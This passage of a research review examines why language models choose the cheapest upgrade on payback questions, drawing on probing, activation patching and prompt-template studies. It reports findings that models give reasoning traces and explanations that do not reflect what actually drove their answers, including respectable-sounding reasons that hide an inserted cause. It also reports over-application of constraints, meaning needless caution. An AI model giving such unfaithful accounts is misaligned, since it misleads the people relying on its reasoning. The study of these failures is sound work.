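Three cost gaps, two versions and two orders make 12 questions with stated savings, and the pair of houses adds four more. Fifty such sets, each with different upgrades and prices, would give 800 questions. If the model has to answer with a single letter, a program can check the answer against the calculated payback periods without a judge.

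## Why models fall back on a simple rule

The payback shortcut has at least four plausible explanations. Each predicts something different, though several could be true of the same model.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The prompt leaves out the savings, so the model goes by the price it can see | Stating the savings removes the mistake |
| The text used in pretraining links "cheap" with "pays back quickly" | The mistake is there after pretraining and persists when the prompt states the savings |
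| Post-training favours certain default answers | The mistake appears or grows during post-training |
| The model represents the savings but gives them little or no weight | Researchers can read the savings from the model's internal state, and changing that state changes the answer |

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further in *post-training*, for example by fine-tuning it on sample requests with good answers (*instruction tuning*) or rewarding the responses that people prefer.

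Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on payback questions, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Missing savings

The retrofit study fits the first explanation well, because its prompt gave the packages' costs but not their savings. The researchers also asked models to consider "energy cost savings" but added no figures, so the recommendations that stayed the same don't count against this explanation.

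Stating the missing fact does help with hidden constraints, as the CORE-100 results showed. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman report that all 14 models they tested did better with a sentence stating the constraint than with neutral filler of similar length. The gains ranged from 2 percentage points (Gemini 3 Pro) to 29 (Llama 4).

But these models had almost certainly learned from their training text that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. If a model does better after being told a fact, that doesn't prove it lacked the fact, because the reminder may only have made the fact more prominent. By contrast, a model can't have learned the savings in a particular home from training. If it still picks the cheapest upgrade when the prompt states those savings, a lack of information can't be the reason.

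### Associations from pretraining

Cheap measures often do pay back first, so a model could learn from accurate text to link low cost with quick payback, and then apply that link where it fails. Tang explains the car-wash mistake in this way. In most text about nearby destinations, walking is the sensible choice, and the model follows that pattern even though it has the knowledge that should override it. This explanation is an interpretation of BrainBench's results, and Tang did not test it separately.

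Language models can use crude associations even for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models relied on many *neurons*, small units inside the network, that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. The researchers found nothing like the column-by-column method that children learn. One neuron, for example, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for accurate arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91% of the most important ones to a recognisable pattern.

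Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It is quite different from the payback shortcut, which leaves out one of the numbers. The neurons' rules are crude, but together they use both numbers, and the researchers identified them from sums that the models got right. The four models also had to answer immediately, whereas a newer model that writes out the division, or runs code to do it, depends much less on getting the whole answer in one step.

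### Defaults from post-training

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces models' biases to pretraining text, the design of the network and post-training. The network's design mainly explains why the order of the options matters, so a shortcut such as deciding on price alone more likely comes from pretraining or post-training.

Early evidence pointed to post-training as a cause. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning on three biases known from psychology. One is the *certainty effect*, an excessive preference for sure things. The models chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair offers the same prizes with both chances divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational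 choice, anyone who takes the $3,000 option in one pair should take it in the other. The original GPT-3 showed no effect. A later version, trained on instructions and human feedback, chose the $3,000 option 67 percentage points more often when it was certain.

The test closest to choosing an upgrade gave less consistent results. The models chose between a cheaper product and a better one, sometimes with a third option, a *decoy*, that was worse than one of the two in every respect. A decoy tends to draw people towards the product that beats it. After instruction tuning, T5 responded more to decoys that favoured the cheaper product, while Mistral responded more to those that favoured the more expensive one. These scores measure the effect of a decoy, not a general preference for low prices, but they don't suggest that instruction tuning pushes every model towards the cheapest option.

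A follow-up study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), attributed the biases mostly to pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases. Models tuned on the same data should show similar biases if instruction data caused them, while models that started from the same pretrained network should do so if pretraining was the cause.

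The second pattern was clearer. The researchers scored each way of grouping the models on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means entirely separate groups. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for instruction data and 0.01 for random grouping. The order was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

Even 0.10 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a lot. Instruction tuning also had large effects. Before tuning, both models scored close to zero on a test of whether a conclusion's plausibility affects judgements of its logic. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Tuning seems to have brought out tendencies whose direction depended on the pretrained model.

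This doesn't show that the pretraining text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in network design. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same network on different documents, which Itzhak and colleagues ruled out as too expensive. Their models are also small and old, and the study covers instruction tuning but not the reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models.

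Post-training may still explain over-application, in which a model acts on a constraint that doesn't hold. Li, Krishnan and Padman compare over-application to the hedging and excessive caution that other researchers attribute to training on human feedback. They did not test any model before and after that training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Models seem unlikely to favour low prices by default, since ratings affected most models' choices more than prices did in the simulated shop.

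### Reading a model's internal state

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every piece of text, and the next layer computes new numbers from these. The lists make up the model's internal state, and researchers who can run the model themselves can record them.

A *linear probe* tests whether the internal state contains a particular piece of information. Researchers record the state for many prompts and label each prompt, for example as "constraint" or "no constraint". A computer then finds weights for the numbers in the state, so that their weighted sum, like the car buyer's, is above zero for one label and below zero for the other. If the sum also gives the right label for new prompts, the state contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

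Li, Krishnan and Padman probed two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 100 scenarios from HOB, the benchmark of hidden constraints, each in one version with the constraint and one without. They recorded each model's internal state at the last piece of text in the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and fitted a separate probe for each layer. They trained the probes on four-fifths of the scenarios and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths so that each served once as the test set.

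The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B, at layer 27 of 40, and 88.0% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, at layer 20 of 24. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that both models encode whether the constraint applies and that their mistakes come from failing to use this information.

### Did the probe detect the constraint or the wording?

A probe can use any difference between two sets of prompts to tell them apart. Here, one set contains original questions and the other contains HOB's loose rewrites, which typically differ from the originals by ten words. If the rewrites tended to be shorter, or often mentioned picking something up, a probe could identify them without any information about the constraint.

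The early-layer results make this a serious worry. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B was already right 82% of the time at layer 2, when the model had done little processing, and the remaining layers added only six percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 77% at layer 2 to 94.5% at layer 27. This larger rise is better evidence that the model works something out about the situation, although later layers might just combine more clues from the wording.

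The paper's controls answer only part of the objection. Testing on new scenarios shows that the probes did not just memorise particular questions, but they could still be detecting a habit of the person or program that wrote the rewrites, which would carry over to new scenarios. The researchers also checked that the probes did about equally well on both kinds of prompt, but a probe that detected only wording could do the same.

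Their evidence that the models don't use the information has the same weakness. They compared the strength of the probe's signal with how strongly the model favoured the right answer and found only weak correlations, 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B. We would expect weak correlations if the models represented the constraint but didn't use it, and also if the probe had picked up wording that has nothing to do with the decision.

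A classifier trained only on the length of each prompt and the words in it would be a useful baseline. If it also reached 88%, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B would show very little. The researchers could also check how the probes label the prompts with a neutral filler sentence, which have extra words but the same constraint. The paper reports neither result. Li and colleagues later built CORE-100, whose pairs typically differ by only a word or two, and they call probing and patching on such pairs "a natural next step".

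### Changing the internal state

*Activation patching* tests whether a part of the internal state affects the answer. Researchers copy that part from one run of the model into another and see what changes. Li, Krishnan and Padman did this in four steps:

1. They ran the model on a question that stated the constraint and saved its state at the last piece of text, in the layer where the probe had worked best.
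2. They ran the model on the original question, which left the constraint unstated.
3. When this second run reached the same layer, they replaced its state at the last piece of text with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.
4. They measured how much the model's preference for the right answer had changed.

They measured the preference with the same kind of score as in the distance experiment, this time comparing the right answer with the shortcut answer. The score is in *nats*, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right answer by *e*, about 2.7.

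| Model and question | Before patching | After patching | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, constraint holds | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint holds | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

For Qwen3-14B, the average increase of 6.38 nats multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590, from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, the odds barely changed. The researchers conclude that information about the constraint can control Qwen3-14B's answer, whereas GPT-OSS-20B contains the information but doesn't use it.

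The patch may have produced the Qwen3-14B result simply by copying the answer "drive" from a question that the model found easy. It replaced the entire state at that position, not only the part that the probe had identified, and by layer 27 that state may already have contained the answer. The questions without the constraint are evidence against this explanation, because copying "drive" into them should have greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, and that preference fell by only 0.84 nats. The researchers mention a further control that would help, in which the saved state comes from a different scenario, but they don't report its results.

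The average also doesn't show how many mistakes the patch corrected. Qwen3-14B already favoured the right answer by 1.40 nats on average, so some of the gain must have come from questions it would have answered correctly without the patch.

GPT-OSS-20B may have shown no effect because the researchers measured its preference at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that on maths, logic and science problems, GPT-OSS-20B typically settles on its answer between 43% and 68% of the way through its reasoning trace. If it does the same on everyday questions, a preference measured at the start is weak evidence of its eventual choice. The low scores before patching, 0.49 and 0.05, are consistent with a model that hasn't yet decided.

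It is therefore plausible that models represent a relevant fact and neglect it, but these experiments don't establish that. "Neglect" may also be too strong. In the distance experiment, needing the car moved the models towards driving, but not far enough. When Li and colleagues hid or replaced parts of the car-wash question, changing the distance moved every model they tested towards driving, while changing the errand had smaller effects in both directions. The errand seems to have had some influence, but less than the distance.

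In a similar experiment on payback, researchers would have to probe separately for the savings and the payback period, because a model could represent the savings accurately without having divided the cost by them. If the researchers found only the savings, the missing step would be the calculation.

### When a reasoning trace states the rule

Some reasoning traces in the retrofit study included the claim that the package with the lowest upfront cost would have the shortest payback. This rule would explain the recommendation if the trace was *faithful*, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines as reflecting the information the model used to reach its answer. But a model could also choose the cheapest package first and then write the rule to justify the choice.

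A model's reasoning trace can change its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists that almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace that gave a reason to avoid that item, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The share of answers that included the item fell from over 99% to 44% for DeepSeek-R1, 14% for Qwen3-8B and 7% for Qwen3-235B.

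The models' later explanations were much less reliable. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. When the inserted reason was an absurd one, a hatred of humans, the models gave it between 1% and 18% of the time. They usually offered some other respectable reason, such as a wish to cover several fields. Reading a model's trace is therefore a better first step than asking it why it chose an upgrade.

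These experiments show that inserted text can affect an answer, but they don't show how often a model's own written steps do. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this by patching. Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate result. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at one of these results with the state from a run in which that result was different. If the model used the step, its final answer should change to match the new result.

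This happened in 76.9% of cases for Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched a random position. Changing the underlying fact worked 83% of the time, so the written steps accounted for most of the effect that the method could detect. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less often, and its rate fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains. Editing the visible text instead of the internal state gave higher rates for both models, so studies that rely on editing may overstate how faithful traces are.

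Following a chain of made-up facts takes several lookups, so writing down each result helps, although a model can also follow the chain internally without using what it wrote. Written steps are even less necessary for picking the cheapest of several upgrades, which only requires comparing prices. Models can also take shortcuts when they do write out steps. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) found that models sometimes chose which fact to use in their step-by-step reasoning based on superficial cues, such as the fact's position or the words it shared with the question.

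Where the rule appears in the trace also matters. Scalena and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In most traces, a single sentence produced most of the model's confidence in its final answer, and this sentence came around the middle on average. Much of the later text looked like careful checking but had little effect on the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before that sentence, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it.

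The study excluded problems that the model could already solve without reasoning. On an easy question, or one where a shortcut gives an answer immediately, the model might decide even earlier, and more of its reasoning trace could be justification for that decision.

The closest test for choices with several criteria compares the weights models report with the weights they use. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person chose between products of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators, using randomly assigned weights for five criteria. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each criterion.

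The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Further training on accurate reports raised both to about 0.75. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, could hardly predict them, so the reports were more than common-sense guesses. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. A model's statement that it mainly considered the upfront cost is therefore some evidence that it did, but far from proof.

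*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, adding the same amount of text without that content should not, and the model shouldn't have settled on its answer before writing the step. Researchers could test this with a payback question that states the savings. They would cut off a trace just before the sentence "the cheapest upgrade pays back first" and ask for an answer. If the model already chose the cheapest upgrade, the sentence came too late to explain the choice. Otherwise, they could replace the sentence with "the payback period is the cost divided by the yearly savings" and see whether the model went on to choose a different upgrade. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence of the same length would show whether any change came from the formula.

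## Naming the criteria and prescribing the steps

When a model leaves out a criterion, the easiest fix to try is a better prompt. Researchers have proposed prompts that range from one extra phrase to a form that the model fills in before it answers. For the payback question, they would look like this.

| Remedy | What the user adds to the question |
|---|---|
| Name the criteria | Consider both the upfront cost and the yearly savings. |
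| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Think step by step before you answer. |
| Ask for preconditions | First list what must be true for an upgrade to pay back soonest. |
| Break the goal into steps | First break the goal into the steps and figures it requires. |
| Give a step template | Write down each upgrade's cost, yearly savings and payback period, then rank them. |

Nobody seems to have compared these five remedies on payback questions. Most of the evidence comes from questions with hidden constraints, such as the car-wash question.

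### Naming the criteria

In the retrofit study, adding a phrase that named both criteria often did not change the models' recommendations. In the shopping experiments, adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive" changed the models' choices greatly, but that sentence indicated how much price mattered, and the prices were on the page. When a homeowner mentions savings without giving figures, the model still has to estimate them.

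A general reminder to be thorough seems to do even less. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question with several different *system prompts*, the instructions a developer places before the user's question. One prompt gave the model the role of an expert adviser and, judging by the wording Jo later published, told it to "consider all relevant factors". None of the model's 20 answers with that prompt recommended driving.

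### General instructions tested on matched pairs

Li and colleagues tested four general instructions on CORE-100, their set of 100 matched pairs. The first three were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary to achieve the goal, and to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. The fourth was to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was absent, and to check whether the model's answer would still achieve the goal.

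The table shows how each instruction changed the models' selectivity, on which a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Think step by step | List preconditions | Break goal into steps | Imagine resource absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |

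Before collecting the data, the researchers registered 12 tests, which cover the first three instructions on the four models. The only statistically reliable improvement came from breaking the goal into steps, which raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, from 0.84 to 0.88. Six of the 12 estimates were negative, and the average change was −0.005.

Running 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold carries up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if there are no real effects. Li and colleagues therefore used a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, which raised the DeepSeek R1 result from 0.003 to 0.038, just under the threshold. Two of the losses, GPT-5.4's with preconditions and GPT-OSS-120B's with goal steps, counted as reliable only without the correction.

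With the instruction, DeepSeek R1 acted on the constraint in 99.7% of cases where it held, up from 96.4%, and applied it slightly less often where it didn't. But the same instruction made GPT-OSS-120B less selective, so DeepSeek R1's improvement is little reason to recommend the instruction for models in general.

Claude Opus 4.6 already caught every constraint, so the instructions could not improve its detection. GPT-5.4 missed 8.4% of constraints, and each of the four instructions reduced that rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Listing preconditions also raised GPT-5.4's over-application by 4.9 points, so this instruction mostly made the model more cautious where caution was unnecessary.

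Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the key resource was absent hurt performance by far the most. Its over-application rate rose from 12% to 43%, while its accuracy when the constraint held barely changed. The model may have treated the imagined shortage as real. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not react this way, so the same prompt can worsen one model's answers without harming another's.

These tests used one wording of each instruction on four models, and other wordings might work better. DeepSeek R1 also reasons at length by default, which leaves little for "think step by step" to add.

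### How listing preconditions seemed to help GPT-5.4

Results on HOB, the researchers' earlier benchmark, had looked much better. When GPT-5.4 listed preconditions first, the share of the 500 prompts that it answered correctly all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. The table breaks down this gain of nine percentage points, and the gains of two other models, by type of prompt. The overall figure also includes types of prompt that the table doesn't list separately.

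| Model | All 500 prompts | Constraint holds | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +9.0 | +10.6 | +12.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +6.6 | −9.9 | +29.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.4 |

The instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score, but the model missed more of the constraints that did apply. The gain came from cases where a constraint did not apply, which the model identified correctly much more often. Someone who adopted the prompt to stop the car-wash mistake would therefore have got more such mistakes.

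That explanation can't account for GPT-5.4's gain, because the model improved on both types of prompt. Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule, which counts a prompt as correct only if the model answers it correctly on all ten tries. A model with a 96.7% chance of answering each prompt correctly on any one try would get all ten right on about 71% of prompts. If that chance rose to 98.1%, it would get all ten right on about 83%, so an improvement of 1.4 points per answer would look like one of 11 or 12. An earlier version of the paper counted single answers and reported a smaller gain for GPT-5.4, from 81.7% to 88.0%.

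About six points remain unexplained. Some of them may come from HOB's judge, which had a description of the hidden constraint. An answer that begins with a list of conditions is more likely to mention that constraint, which may make the answer easier to mark as correct.

Listing preconditions lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.044 on CORE-100, which doesn't rely on a judge and is the better controlled of the two benchmarks. However, the benchmarks use different scenarios, and listing preconditions may improve free-form advice in ways that a choice between two options doesn't capture.

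### Larger harms that may come from the grading

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* tested four similar instructions on ten models, using 100 scenarios from HOB. On average, accuracy rose by one to four percentage points when the constraint held but fell by 42 to 48 points when it did not. Four of the models were also tested on CORE-100, so we can compare the average rise in their over-application across the two sets of tests.

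| Instruction | *LLMs Know the Constraint* | CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | +0.52 | +0.01 |
| List preconditions | +0.47 | +0.01 |
| Break goal into steps | +0.50 | 0.00 |

The researchers found similar harm from longer thinking. They gave four models a budget of 256, 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason with before answering. With the smallest budget, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on questions without the constraint was 4%, compared with 60% in the ordinary test. The other three models scored between 17% and 22% on these questions at every budget. Larger budgets made almost no difference.

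The paper says that Qwen3-32B graded all the answers using HOB's grading prompt, but not which notes it received about each question. We need to know this before relying on the results. A judge with outdated notes, like the one in the CORE-100 audit, would produce the same pattern, because it would mark correct answers as wrong only on questions without the constraint.

The ordinary answers appear to have been graded properly. Without the constraint, GPT-5.4 scored 79% in this paper and 78% on HOB, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 87% in both. If the notes were wrong only for the runs with added instructions or thinking budgets, the grading error would look like an effect of the instructions or budgets.

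DeepSeek R1's scores make a measurement error likely. Its service has no setting for the thinking budget, so the model ran as usual and the researchers recorded the budget they had requested. Its accuracy without the constraint was between 17% and 20% in these runs, compared with 76% in the ordinary test. The requested budget had no effect on the model, so the drop probably came from the grading or some other part of the procedure. The same table lists an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6.

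The lack of any difference between budgets is also less informative than it seems, because Claude's two smallest budgets were both its 1,024-token minimum and GPT-5.4 offered only three levels of effort. Li and colleagues did not vary the thinking budget on CORE-100, so the effect of longer thinking on selectivity remains unknown.

The paper's explanation for the harm may still be partly right. With the added instructions, models mentioned the hidden constraint in 84% to 96% of their answers, and the researchers argue that the models did so whether or not it applied. This could explain a small rise in over-application, such as GPT-5.4's on CORE-100. However, the researchers counted an answer as mentioning the constraint if it shared at least two content words with the constraint's description. "You don't need the car at the car wash to buy a gift card" would count, even though it correctly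 explains why the constraint does not apply.

### A full template on the car-wash question

A *step template* lists what the model must write before it answers. Jo tested one called STAR, taken from job interview advice, which has lines for the situation, task, action and result. On the task line, the model must write what the user needs to accomplish.

Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of six prompts.

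| Prompt | Answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and template | 17 of 20 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, template, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts included the user's car model and that the car was parked in her driveway. They helped much less than the template, which added no information about her situation. The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance, although Jo treats them as separate contributions of five and ten percentage points.

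Jo's explanation centres on the task line. That line was mainly about the car, for example getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers with the role and template, and mainly about the person in the three wrong ones. A task line about moving the car makes "drive" the natural conclusion. But the pattern doesn't prove that the line caused the answer, because a model already likely to answer "drive" might also write a task line about the car. Jo could have tested the explanation by replacing the task line with the other version and letting the model continue.

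Jo also didn't test a version in which walking is right, so the template may only have made the model more likely to say "drive". Jo didn't test a plain request to think step by step either, so the gain may come from writing anything before the answer rather than from these four headings.

Jo also warns that wrong answers written with the template are harder to correct. When asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected at least 95% of its wrong answers without the template, but 67% with the role and template. That 67% is two of only three wrong answers, so this result needs a larger test.

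### The same template in a longer prompt

The template mostly failed when it was used in a working product. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials when the test was repeated. Jo then used the prompt from InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. This prompt contains the same four headings among more than 60 lines of other instructions. With it, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

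Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to give its conclusion before filling in the template. An answer from a separate trial fits this explanation well. The model first recommended walking, then worked through the four headings, found that the car had to be at the destination, and ended by recommending driving.

That answer doesn't seem typical, though. With the profile that scored zero, none of the 20 answers mentioned the constraint that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had just answered too early, at least some of the answers should have mentioned it later. InterviewMate's prompt also asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers and had the model play a job candidate, and either instruction could have kept the model from following the template. Even with the more successful profile, only two of the six correct answers mentioned the constraint.

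Jo didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so we can't tell how much the template helped the newer model in either prompt. The result is still a good reason for developers to test a template inside the full prompt they plan to use. They should also check that no other instruction requires the answer first or leaves too little room for the steps.

### A template for payback periods

A template for the payback question can be much more specific than STAR, because the formula is known. It could ask the model to do the following for every upgrade on the menu:

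1. Write down the upfront cost in dollars.
2. Write down the yearly savings in dollars and their source, such as the user, an energy bill or the model's own estimate.
3. Divide the cost by the yearly savings. If the savings are zero or negative, write "never".
4. Rank the upgrades from the shortest payback period to the longest, with "never" last.
5. List any missing figures. If a figure is an estimate, repeat the calculation with a low and a high value and say whether the ranking changes.
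6. Name the upgrade that pays back first, or say which figure is needed to decide.

For Menu 1, where the user states all the savings, the completed template looks like this.

| Upgrade | Upfront cost | Yearly savings | Source of savings | Payback period | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,500 | $100 | User | 15 years | 3 |
| B | $6,000 | $800 | User | 7.5 years | 1 |
| C | $12,000 | $1,000 | User | 12 years | 2 |

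No figures are missing, so the answer is B. A model that would otherwise choose A for its low price now has to write down A's savings and divide by them. If it copies the figures and divides correctly, price alone can't determine the ranking. A reader can also check each division in the table in a few seconds, while a paragraph of advice is harder to check.

The template should work on Menu 2 as well, whereas a prompt that warned the model against cheap upgrades might get that menu wrong.

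The template can't correct a wrong savings figure. If the user leaves out A's savings in Menu 1 and the model guesses $250 a year instead of the true $100, it will calculate a payback period of six years and wrongly recommend A, even though it follows every step of the template.

The source column and the fifth step make this error easier to notice because the model has to label the $250 as an estimate and try other values. If its plausible range is $80 to $250, A's payback period is between 6 and 19 years. B's is 7.5 years, so the answer depends on whether A saves more than $200 a year, and the model should ask for an energy bill or a contractor's estimate. The model can still label a guess as a fact or choose a range that is too narrow.

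In the retrofit study, the second step would have shown that the savings were missing for all 16 packages. Because that step requires dollar amounts, the models would also have had to include energy prices. They would still have had to guess those prices, so the template alone might not have raised their scores much.

### From unstated conditions to a known formula

The weak results on CORE-100 don't count heavily against a payback template. With a hidden constraint, the model has to think of the relevant condition itself. A request for preconditions is open-ended, so the model may list several that don't matter and then act on one. The author of a payback template already knows which criteria matter and how to combine them. Savings matter for every upgrade, so asking about them can't lead to over-application in the same way.

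For the same reason, Jo's success with STAR is only weak evidence for a payback template. STAR helped the model state a goal it could infer from the question. The model did not have to obtain missing figures or calculate anything.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied numerical choices that are closer to payback. Their models decided whether to act on a possible event, such as a student dropping out. Acting is worthwhile when

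probability of the event ≥ cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

In one example, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. The university should therefore offer support if the chance of a dropout is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. One of the study's prompts is much like a step template, with instructions to estimate the probability, match the payoffs to the actions and compare their expected values.

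The study covers 200 cases from 20 datasets and six small open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers first asked each model for the probability alone. They then presented the same case with different costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. Before any special training, the models often made decisions that contradicted the probability they had just stated. They also changed their probability estimates when costs appeared, although the evidence was the same. The researchers propose fine-tuning as the remedy, rather than a better prompt.

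Both errors have counterparts in payback questions. A model might give the right cost and savings but recommend an upgrade that doesn't follow from them. A template that includes the division and ranking as explicit steps should make this less likely. The price might also influence the model's savings estimate, for example by raising it for an expensive heat pump. A template can't prevent that if the model fills in both figures together. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability in a separate conversation, and a homeowner could ask for the savings before mentioning any prices.

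The researchers also tested whether models notice a missing figure. They replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. The right response was to say what was missing and make no decision. Models they trained for this task learned to identify the missing cost, but made worse decisions when all the figures were there. A payback template that asks for missing data should therefore also be tested on complete menus, to check that the model doesn't ask for more information regardless of what it is given.

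## Counterexamples in the prompt

One remedy that Shu and Zhao suggested is to include a *counterexample* in the prompt, which is a solved case where the simple rule gives the wrong answer. The counterexample should also name the fact that makes the rule fail.

Menu 1 provides one for the rule "take the cheapest":

> A homeowner can install one of three upgrades. A costs $1,500 and saves $100 a year, B costs $6,000 and saves $800, and C costs $12,000 and saves $1,000. A is the cheapest, but it saves so little each year that it takes 1,500 / 100 = 15 years to pay back. B takes 6,000 / 800 = 7.5 years and C takes 12,000 / 1,000 = 12 years, so B pays back first.

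### What one counterexample leaves open

Dividing cost by savings gives the right answer to Menu 1, but so do other rules, such as "avoid the cheapest", "take the middle price" and "take the second option on the list". Those three rules fail on Menu 2, where A saves $300 a year and pays back first. More counterexamples won't rule out "avoid the cheapest", because the cheapest upgrade is the wrong choice in all of them.

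A case in which the cheapest upgrade wins does rule it out:

> If A saves $300 a year and nothing else changes, it pays for itself in 1,500 / 300 = 5 years and comes first. A costs the same in both cases, so whether it comes first depends on its savings.

The two menus list the same prices in the same order, so no rule based only on price or position fits both. The rule "Take A if it saves at least $200 a year, otherwise take B" still fits both. A third menu in which A costs $3,000 and saves $300 a year would contradict that rule, because A would take ten years to pay back, longer than B.

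Each example shows the division as well as the answer, so a model can use both to work out the rule. But it might pick up a pattern in the answers and ignore the division. The closest experiments, all on other tasks, suggest that either can happen.

### Right and wrong answers side by side

In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four solved problems, each with a right and a wrong explanation. The model answered 79.0% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 69.2% when the examples contained only right explanations. On a set of factual questions, adding the wrong explanations raised its score from 40.8% to 56.8%.

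A program produced these wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers or names in the right explanation, so unlike the payback mistake, they contained no tempting rule that the model could learn to avoid. In a preliminary test, the researchers also tried explanations with faulty logic, which are closer to a payback counterexample. Those raised the maths score to 76.0%, while the other four kinds raised it to about 80%.

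The wrong explanations also made the prompt longer, and the researchers did not test an equally long prompt of correct examples. On two other sets of maths problems, the model did worse with ordinary worked examples than with examples that gave only the answers, so part of the improvement there may have come from undoing that harm.

In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) did control for length. They tested seven models, including Llama 3 70B, on four sets of maths problems. Each prompt had eight examples, which all showed either a right answer alone, a wrong and a right answer, or both answers and an explanation of the error. Adding the wrong answers raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 1.6 percentage points. It helped in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and problem set, but Command R did worse on three of the four sets.

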